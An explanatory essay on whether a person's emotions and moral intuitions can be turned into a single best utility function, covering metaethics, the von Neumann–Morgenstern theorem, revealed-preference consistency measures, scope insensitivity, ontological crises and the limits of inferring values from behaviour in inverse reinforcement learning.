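# Turning emotions into a utility function: whether one version is best, and what to do when it rests on a mistaken picture of the world

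## The question and the terms it needs

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes such that a consistent agent prefers whichever option has the higher expected number. Economists use utility functions to describe choice under uncertainty. Some people want to turn their own emotions and moral intuitions, which are mostly what they have to start from, into a utility function that makes their values consistent and settles hard cases.

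In 2011 the computer engineer Wei Dai put three questions about this project to a writer called Jack on LessWrong, a rationality discussion site. Is there a best rationalisation of a person's values, or is "any rationalization as good as another"? Should a moral theory only fit the person's emotions as closely as possible, or should simplicity and elegance count too? And what should the person do if the most straightforward translation of the emotions into a utility function rests on a "crazy ontology", a mistaken picture of what the world contains, and nobody can see how to restate the values in terms of the right picture or the current best guess at it?

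### The post Dai was answering

Dai was commenting on a post of 22 August 2011, Jack's *A Sketch of an Anti-Realist Metaethics*, which starts from the idea that beliefs relate to reality as a map relates to territory. If a perfect map were written out as a list of sentences, each sentence would be a fact. Jack defines moral realism as the claim that some set of those sentences gives a complete account of morality, and anti-realism as the denial of that claim. The argument for anti-realism begins with motivation, because someone who sincerely judges that stealing is wrong seems to feel some pull against stealing, while a description of the world alone has no such pull. Jack therefore groups moral judgements with preferences, not beliefs. On this view, a moral statement expresses the speaker's utility function, in the way "Mmmm chocolate!" expresses a taste that "I prefer chocolate to vanilla"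 only reports. These preferences feel like emotions, which the brain projects onto the world so that they seem to be properties of acts. Jack takes the idea of projection from David Hume and finds support for it in psychopaths, who have an impaired amygdala (a part of the brain involved in emotion) and fail to distinguish moral rules from conventions.

One reply is that a perfect map would also describe Jack's brain, including its utility function, so the map would contain the moral facts. Jack answers that people don't consult such a description when they make moral judgements. If Jack came to enjoy causing suffering and to think it right, causing suffering still wouldn't be moral by Jack's current standards. Jack admits that this reaction may be uncommon and that someone should test it. A commenter instead attacked the premise that moral judgement always motivates, pointing out that some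 psychopaths agree they have done evil but say they don't care. This is a problem for Jack's argument for anti-realism, but much less of one for Dai's questions, since a person can want to put their emotions in a consistent order whether or not the premise is true.

The two labels need a firmer definition than Jack's because philosophers use them loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* reports that there is no consensus on what realism means, and quotes Crispin Wright's remark that someone who declares herself a realist has "accomplished little more than to clear her throat". A workable definition is that moral realists believe in moral facts that hold regardless of what anyone feels about them or would endorse, and anti-realists don't. A realist can say that slavery would be wrong even if everyone, including the slaves, had always approved of it. An anti-realist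 may detest slavery just as much, and work just as hard to end it, without believing that any such fact makes it wrong.

The words "about them" matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a worry that if any dependence on minds made a view anti-realist, anti-realism would be trivially true, since few people doubt that an act's wrongness has something to do with the intention behind it or the pain it causes. Pain is in the mind, but a realist can still hold that causing it is wrong regardless of what anyone thinks.

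Anti-realists also differ among themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*, error theorists think that moral statements try to describe moral facts but are false because there are no such facts. Non-cognitivists think that moral statements don't describe anything and are closer to booing or hissing. Jack thinks the difference is mostly one of emphasis. In his doctoral dissertation, Joshua Greene uses similar reasoning to reach a conclusion much like Jack's, that moral realism is false and that psychology and evolution explain why it appears true.

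For a moral realist, a utility function could match someone's emotions perfectly and still be mistaken, just as an accurate record of someone's beliefs about geography can contain errors. An anti-realist has no moral facts to check the function against, so Dai's first question is harder for Jack to answer than it would be for a realist. Jack has to explain what could make one utility function better than another without appealing to such facts. His short reply was that it depends on what the person wants the model for.

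### Three meanings of "rationalisation"

Jack introduced the word "rationalisation" in reply to an objection from Dai. Dai had said that people reflect on their emotions and sometimes override them, as when someone argues themselves into utilitarianism and then acts on it. Jack was sceptical, and argued that when a person takes up both a new moral theory and new behaviour, either their picture of the facts has changed, or their basic values have shifted for some internal cause (a change in hormone levels, say) and they have adopted the theory as a rationalisation of the shift. Jack was using the word in its everyday, unflattering sense of an excuse, but Dai plainly meant something else by it when Dai then asked what would make a rationalisation the *best* one.

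The term "utility function" has at least three meanings. An example that illustrates them is a man who gives money to the hospice where his father died and nothing to a malaria charity that would save more lives.

He may give an excuse, which is a stated reason that did not influence his decision. Asked about the malaria charity, he says that overseas charities waste their money, though he has never looked into it and did not decide on that basis.

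He may instead look for a consistent representation of what he cares about. This could be a utility function that gives weight to lives saved, and extra weight to people and places he has ties with, in proportions that reproduce his considered choices. It does not have to describe why he gave on the day. A representation succeeds to the degree that it fits, meaning that it reproduces the emotions and judgements it is meant to express.

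Or he may want a justification, an argument that he is *right* to favour the hospice. Fit does not provide one, because even a perfect representation of a cruel man's values does not justify them.

Dai's question is about representation, so a rationalisation here means a utility function offered as the consistent expression of a person's emotions and intuitions. This sense is harder to separate from justification than from making excuses, and the difficulty begins with Dai's second question. Suppose two utility functions fit a person's feelings about equally well, but one is simpler. Someone might choose the simpler one for convenience, or because they believe it is more likely to be *correct*. In the second case, they are judging the functions by something besides the person's feelings.

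### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem guarantees

People usually want a utility function, rather than a list of principles or a ranking, because of a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. The theorem concerns preferences over lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with stated probabilities. A guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery with one prize. The version that textbooks now use has four axioms.

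- Completeness. Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. "I can't compare these" is never the answer.
- Transitivity. An agent who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C. This excludes going round in circles.
- Continuity. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. No outcome is so good or so terrible that the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else.
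- Independence. If the agent prefers A to B, they also prefer a gamble that yields A with some probability, and otherwise C, to the same gamble with B in A's place. The part that the two gambles share makes no difference.

An agent whose preferences meet all four conditions has a utility function $u$ on outcomes such that they prefer one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is $\sum_i p_i u(x_i)$, where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $x_i$. The function is unique except for its unit and zero point. Any other function that represents the same preferences in this way has the form $v = au + b$ with $a$ positive, much as Fahrenheit is a rescaled and shifted Celsius.

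An example shows where the numbers come from. A woman's dog has a limp after an accident, and she is considering surgery. She ranks the three possible outcomes from best to worst: the dog recovers fully, keeps its limp, or dies under the anaesthetic. We give recovery a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0. These two numbers are arbitrary, as long as recovery gets the higher one. To find the utility of the limp, we ask her what chance of recovery would leave her indifferent between the dog keeping its limp and an operation that ends in either recovery or death. If she says 80 per cent, the limp has a utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

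Her other choices now follow. An operation with a 70 per cent chance of recovery and a 30 per cent chance of death has an expected utility of 0.7, which is below 0.8, so she turns it down. A gentler treatment with a 50 per cent chance of recovery, a 40 per cent chance of no change and a 10 per cent chance of death has an expected utility of 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.82, so she accepts it. This treatment amounts to a 40 per cent chance of the limp she already has and a 60 per cent chance of a gamble with a five in six chance of recovery. She prefers that gamble to the limp, because five in six is better than 80 per cent, so by the independence axiom she must also prefer the treatment to the limp.

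If her numbers are multiplied by 100 and reduced by 50, the outcomes score 50, 30 and −50. The operation now scores 20 and the treatment 32, against 30 for the limp, so every decision stays the same. The minus sign on death carries no information. Rescaling preserves the ratio of the gaps, so the step from death to limp is still four times the step from limp to recovery. Squaring the original numbers instead gives 1, 0.64 and 0. This keeps her ranking of the outcomes but scores the 70 per cent operation above the limp, so the squared function describes someone more willing to gamble than she is.

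The theorem doesn't determine what anyone should prefer, and it applies equally to an owner who would like the dog dead. The numbers summarise a pattern of preference. They don't measure how strongly anyone feels or show that a brain computes them. Jack uses "utility function" more loosely, to mean whatever in a person turns beliefs into choices, which everyone has. Dai was using the strict sense in replying that people don't have a utility function and that anyone who wants one has to construct it.

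The theorem also takes probabilities as given. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, objects that this limits the theorem's reach, since people seldom know the odds outside a casino. Another replies that a single source of known odds is enough. Suppose the dog's owner is indifferent between an operation of unknown risk and a wheel of fortune that gives recovery 60 times in 100 and death otherwise. Then she is treating the operation as 60 per cent likely to succeed, and the theorem applies as before. The first commenter accepts this but points out that the method needs an agent whose estimates of what will happen can be cleanly separated from their evaluation of it. Emotions may mix the two. An owner's dread of the anaesthetic may be partly a guess about the risk and partly a measure of how bad the death would be, and her choices alone may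 not show how much of each.

### The two conditions

If a person's preferences met the axioms, Dai's first question would be easy to answer, because only one utility function would represent those preferences, apart from the choice of unit and zero point. But the theorem that guarantees this applies only to someone who already has consistent preferences over a fixed set of outcomes.

Emotions can undermine this consistency. At home, watching the dog struggle on the stairs, the owner says she would accept an 80 per cent chance of recovery. In the vet's waiting room, she wants 95 per cent. She means both answers, but the first gives the limp a utility of 0.8 and the second gives it 0.95. Constructing a single function requires setting aside one of her feelings or compromising between them, and the theorem doesn't determine which to do.

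A change of ontology threatens the fixed set of outcomes. An ontology is the stock of things, properties and possible states that a model of the world contains. A medieval physician's ontology included four humours, whose balance was health, while a modern physician's includes hormones and bacteria but no humours. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems*, points out that if an agent's goal is defined in terms of its ontology, the goal may no longer be well defined when the agent replaces that ontology. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, and holds that the agent must resolve it before it can make plans towards its goal. LessWrong's short reference entry *Ontological crisis* applies the term to people as well, with the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild their preferences around a new view of the world.

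This differs from ordinary learning. When the vet finds that the dog has a weak heart, the owner's probabilities change but her three outcomes stay the same, so she can still use her utility function to decide what to do. Now suppose that the believer's function gives 1 to a soul saved and 0 to a soul lost, and that the believer comes to think there are no souls. The possible futures in the new model differ in how kind and how long people's lives are, but the old function gives no number to any of them, so it can't even rate them as equally good.

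Before the believer can use the function again, someone has to supply a translation, which restates the old value in terms of things the new model contains. Jack expected that the best available ontology would always contain some "loose analog" of the things people's emotions are about, and advised fitting the values to it as well as possible. Dai was less sure that the emotions should be translated at all.

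## Whether any utility function fits a person's feelings

Before anyone can translate a utility function into a new ontology, they need one that fits the person's feelings in the old ontology. Economists have studied a closely related problem since the 1960s, using choices instead of feelings. They take a record of what someone chose and what else they could have had, and check whether there is a utility function that all the choices maximise.

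In a trivial sense, some utility function always fits. A function that gives every outcome the same number fits any record of choices, because someone who doesn't care what happens might choose anything. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) point out in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* that fitting a function is therefore uninformative unless something limits how much indifference it may contain. For shopping, the usual limit is the assumption that more of a good is always better.

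### Exact fit

Suppose a man spends £10 on tea and coffee on each of two days. On Monday tea costs £1 a packet and coffee £2, and he buys two packets of tea and four of coffee. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and he buys four of tea and two of coffee. On Monday he could have bought Tuesday's basket for £8 and spent the other £2 on more tea or coffee, so if he likes both, he must value Monday's basket more. But on Tuesday he could have bought Monday's basket for £8, so by the same reasoning he must value Tuesday's more. No utility function that rises with the amounts of tea and coffee can fit both choices.

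The rule he broke is the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference. When someone buys one basket although they could have afforded another, economists say the choice reveals a preference for the first, which is strict if the other was cheaper. These preferences form chains, so someone who picks A over B and B over C has revealed a preference for A over C. The axiom says that if a chain leads from A to C, no single choice may reveal a strict preference for C over A. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of choices from ordinary budgets obeys this axiom if and only if some continuous, increasing utility function fits it exactly. Crawford and Pless (2026) note in *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* that a shopper who passes the test only chooses as if maximising utility, without consciously doing so.

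An exact fit doesn't make the function unique. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes a full set of preferences, but a shopping record covers only a few baskets, so two functions can rank those baskets the same way and rank others differently. When the choices break the axiom, no increasing function fits, and the "best" one can only be the nearest by some measure.

### Three measures of nearness

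Afriat measured inconsistency as wasted money. His method counts a chosen basket as revealed better than another only if the other would have cost less than some fraction *e* of what the person spent. Afriat's efficiency index is the largest *e* at which the contradictions disappear. For the man buying tea and coffee it is 0.8, because each day he spent £10 and the other basket would have cost £8. His inconsistency is therefore treated as equivalent to wasting a fifth of his money. According to *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024), this is by far the most widely used measure. Apesteguia and Ballester object that it reflects only the largest contradiction, and that it depends on prices, which may have little to do with what the person cares about.

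In 1985, Martijn Houtman and J. A. H. Maks proposed finding the largest set of choices that are consistent with one another. *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index* (2026) describes this as finding the fewest outliers whose removal leaves all the remaining choices optimal. In the tea and coffee example, removing either of the two choices is enough. The measure ignores how bad a discarded choice was, but it needs no prices, which helps with feelings because they don't come with a budget. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) adopts it for a similar reason, because Afriat's index shrinks budgets towards a fixed point and some kinds of data have no natural point to use.

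Apesteguia and Ballester's own measure, the swaps index, looks at how badly a choice conflicts with a ranking. If a person takes the option that a ranking places third on the menu, they have passed over two better ones, and that counts as two swaps. The index is the smallest average number of swaps that any ranking can achieve:

$$\text{swaps index}=\min_R \sum_{(M,c)} q(M,c)\,s_R(M,c)$$

Here $q(M,c)$ is the share of all the person's choices in which they face menu $M$ and pick $c$, and $s_R(M,c)$ is the number of options on that menu that ranking $R$ places above $c$. The swaps preference is the ranking that achieves the minimum.

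The last two measures can rank people's consistency differently. Apesteguia and Ballester applied both to an older experiment in which 128 children and young adults each chose from 11 menus. Making one participant's choices consistent takes either removing two of the 11 or making five swaps. For another participant, it takes either removing three choices or making three swaps. The first participant is therefore more consistent by Houtman and Maks's measure, and the second is more consistent by the swaps index.

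The paper also proves that the swaps preference is usually unique. Suppose someone has a true ranking and sometimes makes mistakes, but for any two options, they choose the better over the worse more often than the reverse. Then the true ranking is a swaps preference, and if every possible menu appears in the data, it is the only one. This condition holds for people whose valuations vary at random and for people who occasionally pick the wrong option by accident. It can fail for someone who tends to overlook good options. Lu and Netzer extend the result to ordinary consumer choice, under a similar condition that some models of error violate.

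Apesteguia and Ballester show that, even without assuming a true ranking, ties between rankings almost never happen when the frequencies can take any value. They add that this doesn't hold for a finite number of data points with one choice per menu, although ties become rarer as the number of options grows. A person trying to order their feelings about a handful of cases has roughly this second kind of data.

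They also prove that the swaps index is the only measure, up to a change of scale, that meets seven conditions. Houtman and Maks's measure meets all but the one requiring a bad choice from a large menu to count as much as the corresponding bad choices from smaller menus added together. That condition is reasonable, but the paper's argument for preferring swaps doesn't work for someone who doesn't accept it. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) criticizes the swaps index for largely ignoring whether the *probabilities* of a person's choices are transitive, for instance whether someone who usually picks A over B and B over C also usually picks A over C.

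A swaps preference is only a ranking, so any numbers in the right order represent it. A utility function that also handles gambles has to come from a ranking that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and this restriction can change which ranking is nearest. In one of Apesteguia and Ballester's examples, the nearest ranking places *x* above *y*. But the independence axiom requires *x* and *y* to be in the same order as two other options, and the person's choice between those two implies the opposite order. The nearest ranking that satisfies the axiom places *y* above *x*.

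### A circle of feelings

Feelings, unlike purchases, seem to vary in strength. Suppose a woman has a free Saturday. She feels with strength 3 that she should visit her grandmother (A) rather than see a friend's play (B). She feels with strength 2 that she should see the play rather than help at a food bank (C). She feels with strength 1 that she should help at the food bank rather than visit her grandmother. No utility function agrees with all three feelings.

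She only needs to drop one of her three feelings to get a consistent order, but any of them will do, so she has three equally good answers. Dropping the first gives B, C, A, dropping the second gives C, A, B, and dropping the third gives A, B, C.

If she drops the feelings with the smallest total strength that leaves a consistent order, she gives up only the feeling of strength 1, and the order is A, B, C. Apesteguia and Ballester show that finding the swaps preference amounts to the same calculation, with frequencies as the weights. Replacing frequencies with strengths is a further assumption, since a feeling she has three times as often needn't be three times as strong.

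Or she can keep all three feelings and look for scores whose differences come as close as possible to the strengths. The method of least squares chooses $a$, $b$ and $c$ to minimise

$$(a-b-3)^2+(b-c-2)^2+(c-a-1)^2.$$

The differences $a-b$, $b-c$ and $c-a$ add up to 0, but the strengths of her feelings add up to 6, so the differences must fall short of the strengths by a total of 6. The sum of the squared shortfalls is smallest when each difference falls short by 2, which gives $a-b=1$, $b-c=0$ and $c-a=-1$. Visiting her grandmother therefore scores one point more than the play and the food bank, which tie.

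*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) generalises this calculation by splitting any set of pairwise comparisons into a part that scores can reproduce and a circular part. Her squared strengths sum to 14, and the circular part, with strength 2 at every step, accounts for 12 of that. Even the closest utility function by this measure therefore fits her feelings poorly.

The choice of measure could change what she does. If her grandmother is away, she goes to the play if she drops the least strength, but least squares ties the play with the food bank and leaves her to toss a coin, although she feels quite clearly that the play comes before the food bank. If her first feeling, for her grandmother over the play, had strength 4 instead of 3, least squares would rank the food bank above the play, because the stronger feeling lowers the play's score. Dropping the least strength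 would still give A, B, C. If she adds up the misses without squaring them, she gets almost no guidance. A three-way tie and the order A, B, C with gaps of one point both miss by 6, and no scores miss by less.

One commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* argues that approximating inconsistent preferences with a utility function may be no great loss, because nobody could fully satisfy them anyway. Another gives an example of why the method of approximation matters. They love their children and like chocolate, but at any given moment they are much more likely to be fed up with their children than with chocolate. They want their stronger but less steady preference for their children to win, so a method that favored steady feelings over unsteady ones would badly misrepresent what they want.

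### How consistent people's choices are

If people were almost perfectly consistent, the choice of measure would rarely matter. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) tested whether they are by giving 1,182 Dutch adults 25 decisions each. In each round, participants divided points between two accounts at an exchange rate that varied between rounds. They knew that one of the two accounts, picked at random with equal odds, would determine their earnings.

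Choi and colleagues found an average efficiency index of 0.881, which means budgets would have to shrink by about 12 per cent to remove a typical participant's contradictions. Simulated participants who chose at random all contradicted themselves and averaged 0.659, so most real participants were far from random. 45.2 per cent of participants scored above 0.95, which some economists treat as close enough to consistent. Only 22.8 per cent had no contradictions, so a utility function could exactly fit the choices of fewer than a quarter of participants.

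People can choose consistently and still choose badly. Someone who puts every point in the blue account gets a perfect consistency score of 1, even though in many rounds the red account offers more points at the same odds. To detect such choices, Choi and colleagues combined each person's choices with their mirror images, in which the two accounts are swapped. The average score fell to 0.733.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, asked whether consistency is a general trait. They ran a similar experiment with 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China, and compared the results with records of what the same people spent on meat and vegetables over 24 months. The average index was 0.941 in the experiment, where 28.2 per cent of people had no contradictions, and 0.946 in the supermarket, where 15.5 per cent had none. But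 people's scores with tokens in the experiment were uncorrelated with their scores in the supermarket.

The supermarket score also looks less impressive when compared with chance. Chen and colleagues compared each person's score with the scores from random reshufflings of their own spending. By this test, 77 per cent of people were approximate utility maximisers in the experiment, but only 23 per cent were in the supermarket. Within each setting, Afriat's index, Houtman and Maks's measure and two others ranked people's consistency similarly, with an average correlation of about 0.81. But this correlation only covers how inconsistent people are, and the measures may still lead to different utility functions for the same person.

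Crawford and Pless found far less consistency in the daily, item-by-item purchases of 1,664 Danish households, with an average index of only 0.51. Earlier studies of grocery data had reported 0.97 and 0.99, but they added purchases up by month and grouped similar products together. Daily records contain many more chances for contradiction, and monthly totals may average real contradictions away. The low figure also depends heavily on guessed prices, because about 98 per cent of the prices were missing. A price appeared in the data only when the household bought the item, so Crawford and Pless filled the gaps with random draws from the prices they did have for that item, and averaged the results over 1,000 rounds of draws.

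Shoppers could also have gotten any of these scores by choosing perfectly each time while their tastes changed between choices. Crawford and Pless acknowledge that no one can tell this from bad shopping by looking at purchases alone. They also found that people who reported stress or anxiety were more consistent than others in similar circumstances, perhaps because worry makes people pay attention to prices. If that is right, strong emotion doesn't always make a person harder to represent with a utility function.

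### From feelings to numbers

Unlike a choice, a feeling doesn't come with a set of options and a selection from them. Someone who wants to treat their feelings as data has to decide what each feeling is about, how strong it is, and whether its strength should grow with the size of the thing it is about. That last decision can matter more than which measure of fit they use.

The standard example is a study by William Desvousges and colleagues, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, recounts in *Scope Insensitivity*. The researchers asked three groups of people how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The group asked about 2,000 birds said $80, the one asked about 20,000 said $78, and the one asked about 200,000 said $88, which is 10% more than the first group for a hundred times as many birds.

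These answers aren't inconsistent in Afriat's sense. Each group answered only one question, and even a single person who gave all three answers might have a utility function that rises steeply for the first 2,000 birds and is nearly flat after that (the small dip in the middle could be noise). The difficulty arises if that person also feels that every bird matters equally, because then the value of a rescue has to be proportional to the number of birds, and they need a value for one bird.

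A utility function that values all birds equally can be based on the answer for 2,000 birds or the answer for 200,000. If 2,000 birds are worth $80, each bird is worth 4 cents, and 200,000 birds are worth $8,000. If 200,000 birds are worth $88, each bird is worth 0.044 cents, and 2,000 birds are worth 88 cents. Each function fits one answer exactly and misses the other by a factor of about ninety.

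In *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*, Yudkowsky describes a study in which people gave much more to save one sick child than to save a group of eight, although the sum needed was the same. He thinks this is because brains can't multiply feelings by eight. He questions the idea that each child's good fortune devalues the others', because the billions of children elsewhere would then make it pointless to help this one. He accepts that the value of a single event, such as a piece of music, may be very complicated, but for numbers of lives he advises us to "shut up and multiply".

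Dai reversed the slogan in a LessWrong post called "Shut Up and Divide?". Someone whose concern for one person doesn't match their concern for many could start with their mild concern for the many and conclude that they should care very little about the one. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't obviously rule this out. He says that three lives are one and one and one, which, if right, shows that the values of lives add up. But they would add up whatever one life is worth, so his argument doesn't show which feeling to start from.

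A person could also reject the straight line and keep the curve. Their concern would then really level off, perhaps because they care about having helped and a second rescue adds less to that than the first. The curve fits the bird answers better than either straight line, but the person must give up the feeling that each bird matters equally, or at least leave it out of their utility function.

Finding the nearest straight line doesn't settle the matter, because which line is nearest depends on how we measure distance. Ordinary least squares on the three dollar amounts gives about 0.048 cents a bird. This is almost the same as dividing, because the largest group of birds dominates the calculation. If we instead measure errors as ratios, so that being out by a factor of ten counts the same at any scale, the nearest line gives about 0.41 cents a bird. It values the three rescues at roughly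 $8, $82 and $819, which fits the middle answer well but misses each of the others by a factor of nearly ten.

*Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* describes Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne's proposal that people who expect to be asked to help many victims dampen their emotions in advance to avoid being overwhelmed. Cameron and Payne found that only people who were relatively good at regulating their emotions felt more sympathy for one victim than for eight. That is a reason to distrust how weakly people feel about large groups. But according to *Scope Insensitivity*, people who hear about thousands of birds picture a single exhausted one with oil on its feathers. Someone who thinks that such a vivid image exaggerates their concern has a reason to distrust their strong feeling about a single victim.

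## Telling what a person values from the mistakes they make

A woman who is afraid of flying visits her sister every Christmas by train and ferry, which takes a day and a half and costs more than the two-hour flight. She could write her utility function in at least two ways. She could give flying a low score, as she would any other experience she dislikes, and then the train is the better option. Or she could score only money, time, safety and her sister's company. Then the plane is better, and her fear stops her from taking it.

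The first function scores higher on measures of fit because it reproduces her choices and the second doesn't. But preferring it for that reason assumes that her choices show what she values, which is the question to be settled. The answer affects how to help her. A friend should buy her a train ticket if flying is bad for her, but might do better to pay for treatment if fear is getting in her way.

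### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) shows that observation alone can do little to settle such cases. The paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a person's goals from their behaviour, but its argument applies equally to human observers.

In their model, a person passes through a series of situations and takes an action in each. The person's policy, $\pi$, lists what they would do in every possible situation. A reward function, $R$, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. Like the utility functions described earlier, it represents what the person values, but it scores single steps rather than outcomes. A planner, $p$, takes in a reward function and gives out a policy. It represents how the person turns their values into behaviour, including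 their biases and errors. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person's behaviour if $p(R)=\pi$.

Both accounts of the woman pair a planner with a reward function, and both pairs are compatible with her behaviour. In one, the planner is rational and the reward function penalises flying. In the other, the reward function has no such penalty, and the planner pursues rewards sensibly except when a plane is involved.

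Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up. This assumption is generous to the observer, and it means watching for longer can't help. Talking is an action too, so the policy also covers what the woman would say if someone asked her about planes.

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, since a planner can ignore the reward function and always output the policy. The woman's behaviour is therefore compatible with a passion for flying, hatred of her sister, or any other values.

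Guessing wrong can be expensive. The regret of a policy is how much reward someone loses by following it instead of the best one:

$$\operatorname{Reg}(\pi,R)=V^{*}_{R}-V^{\pi}_{R}$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{R}$ is the total reward to expect from following $\pi$, and $V^{*}_{R}$ is the most that any policy could be expected to yield. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that for every policy $\pi$,

$$\max_{R}\operatorname{Reg}(\pi,R)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\max_{\pi',R}\operatorname{Reg}(\pi',R).$$

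In words, whatever a helper does, there is some reward function under which their loss is at least half the largest possible for any helper and any reward function. For example, say the friend must buy one of two tickets, knowing only that one is worth 1 to the woman and the other −1. Choosing either ticket outright risks a loss of 2, the largest possible. Tossing a coin gives an expected loss of 1 whichever ticket is right, and no method guarantees less. This bound covers the worst case over all reward functions, including some that nobody would believe, so it doesn't show that a sensible guess will usually go this badly.

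### Why preferring simplicity doesn't help

The planner in that one-line proof is absurd, and a natural response is to look for the simplest pair that produces the behaviour, much as scientists look for the simplest theory when many fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a full description of a thing. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, since the program would have to contain more or less the whole list.

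The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. For any two languages, the complexities differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one into the other, but this constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for their favourite theory of the woman and every rival theory takes millions of characters. To exclude such languages, Armstrong and Mindermann consider only those in which a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function or negating both, add at most a small amount $c$ to a description's length. How small $c$ has to be is a matter of judgement, and nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

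They then construct three pairs that produce exactly the right behaviour and are useless as accounts of what anyone values.

- An indifferent planner with zero reward. The woman wants nothing, and her brain produces train journeys much as a clock produces ticks.
- A greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the woman does and 0 for everything else. She wants exactly what she does at every moment, even when she drops her keys.
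- The negation of the greedy pair. Whatever she does has a reward of −1, everything else has 0, and the planner always takes the action with the lowest reward. She hates everything she does and never fails to do it.

A short instruction (apply the planner to the reward function) turns the simplest compatible pair into the policy, and another short instruction turns the policy into any of the three useless pairs. In a language of the permitted kind, the two steps together add at most $c$ to the complexity. So no compatible pair, including the true one, can be simpler than the useless ones by more than $c$.

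A similar argument shows that a person's values and their exact opposite are about equally simple. In the account where fear interferes, the woman wants to see her sister, save money and stay safe. We can reverse the reward function, so that she wants to be lonely, poor and in danger, and change the planner so that it reverses any reward function before acting on it. The two reversals cancel out, and she still takes the train to her sister's. Armstrong and Mindermann define the reversed planner $-p$ by $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$, so that $(-p)(-R)=p(R)$. The new description is only a couple of minus signs longer, but a helper who believed it would try to make her lonely and poor and put her in danger.

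Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting the time a program takes to run doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring a simple planner or a simple reward function doesn't help either, because each of the three useless pairs has one trivial half. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but probably not a mixture that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in others.

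### How much of this is proved

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, and that the three useless pairs produce the behaviour they are built from. For languages that meet their definition, they also prove that those three pairs are at most $c$ more complex than the simplest compatible pair, and that reversing a pair changes its complexity by at most $c$. The same claims about "reasonable" languages in general are only semi-formal, because "reasonable" has no agreed definition.

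They go further and conjecture that a sensible pair is more complex than the useless ones. Their arguments are informal. A sensible pair has to specify how strong every bias is in every situation, including why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures, and even the same person on different occasions, disagree about what is rational, so a sensible pair contains many choices that the policy doesn't determine. People have also long tried and failed to find a simple way to infer values from behaviour.

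These arguments show that a sensible pair is complicated, but the conjecture holds only if it is complicated compared with the shortest program for the behaviour. If the woman's brain contains something like values and something like a planner, the shortest program might work by running them, and the sensible pair would then be about as simple as any other. So I think the conjecture is unproven, but simplicity still wouldn't pick out her values, because the useless pairs and the reversed pair would be within $c$ of the sensible one. Which pair was shortest by a few characters could depend on the choice of language.

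Someone might also object that the same argument would give us reason to doubt physics, because a physicist could describe the universe by putting its entire history into the initial conditions and having laws that do nothing. Nobody doubts physics for that reason. But someone who only wants to predict the woman's travels doesn't need to choose between the pairs, because they all predict the same journeys. The choice matters when we ask what would be good for her, and no further journey can test the answer.

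### What behaviour reveals once the planner is fixed

An observer who assumes a particular planner can learn much more, but the reward function still isn't unique. Suppose we give the woman a bonus of 5 for setting out and take it away when her journey ends, wherever it ends. If she doesn't discount the future, the same journeys are still best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described changes of this kind in 1999. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much ambiguity remains under each of the planners researchers usually assume.

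This ambiguity does little harm if the observer only wants to know which of the journeys she already faces is best. Assuming the wrong planner does more harm. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate ask how far a person can depart from the assumed planner before the inferred values are wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) concludes that even mild departures can lead to very large errors.

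Suppose, for example, that treatment for the woman's phobia would cause her 5 units of distress now and let her fly from next year, and she turns it down. An observer who assumes that she counts next year's benefits at 90 per cent of their value will conclude that being able to fly is worth at most about 5.6 units to her. If she really counts them at 50 per cent, it could be worth as much as 10. The two limits differ only because the observer misjudged her impatience.

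### Assumptions that people share

People judge each other's mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so people must share some assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they didn't get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions about what counts as a value or a mistake "normative assumptions", and compare the need for them to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

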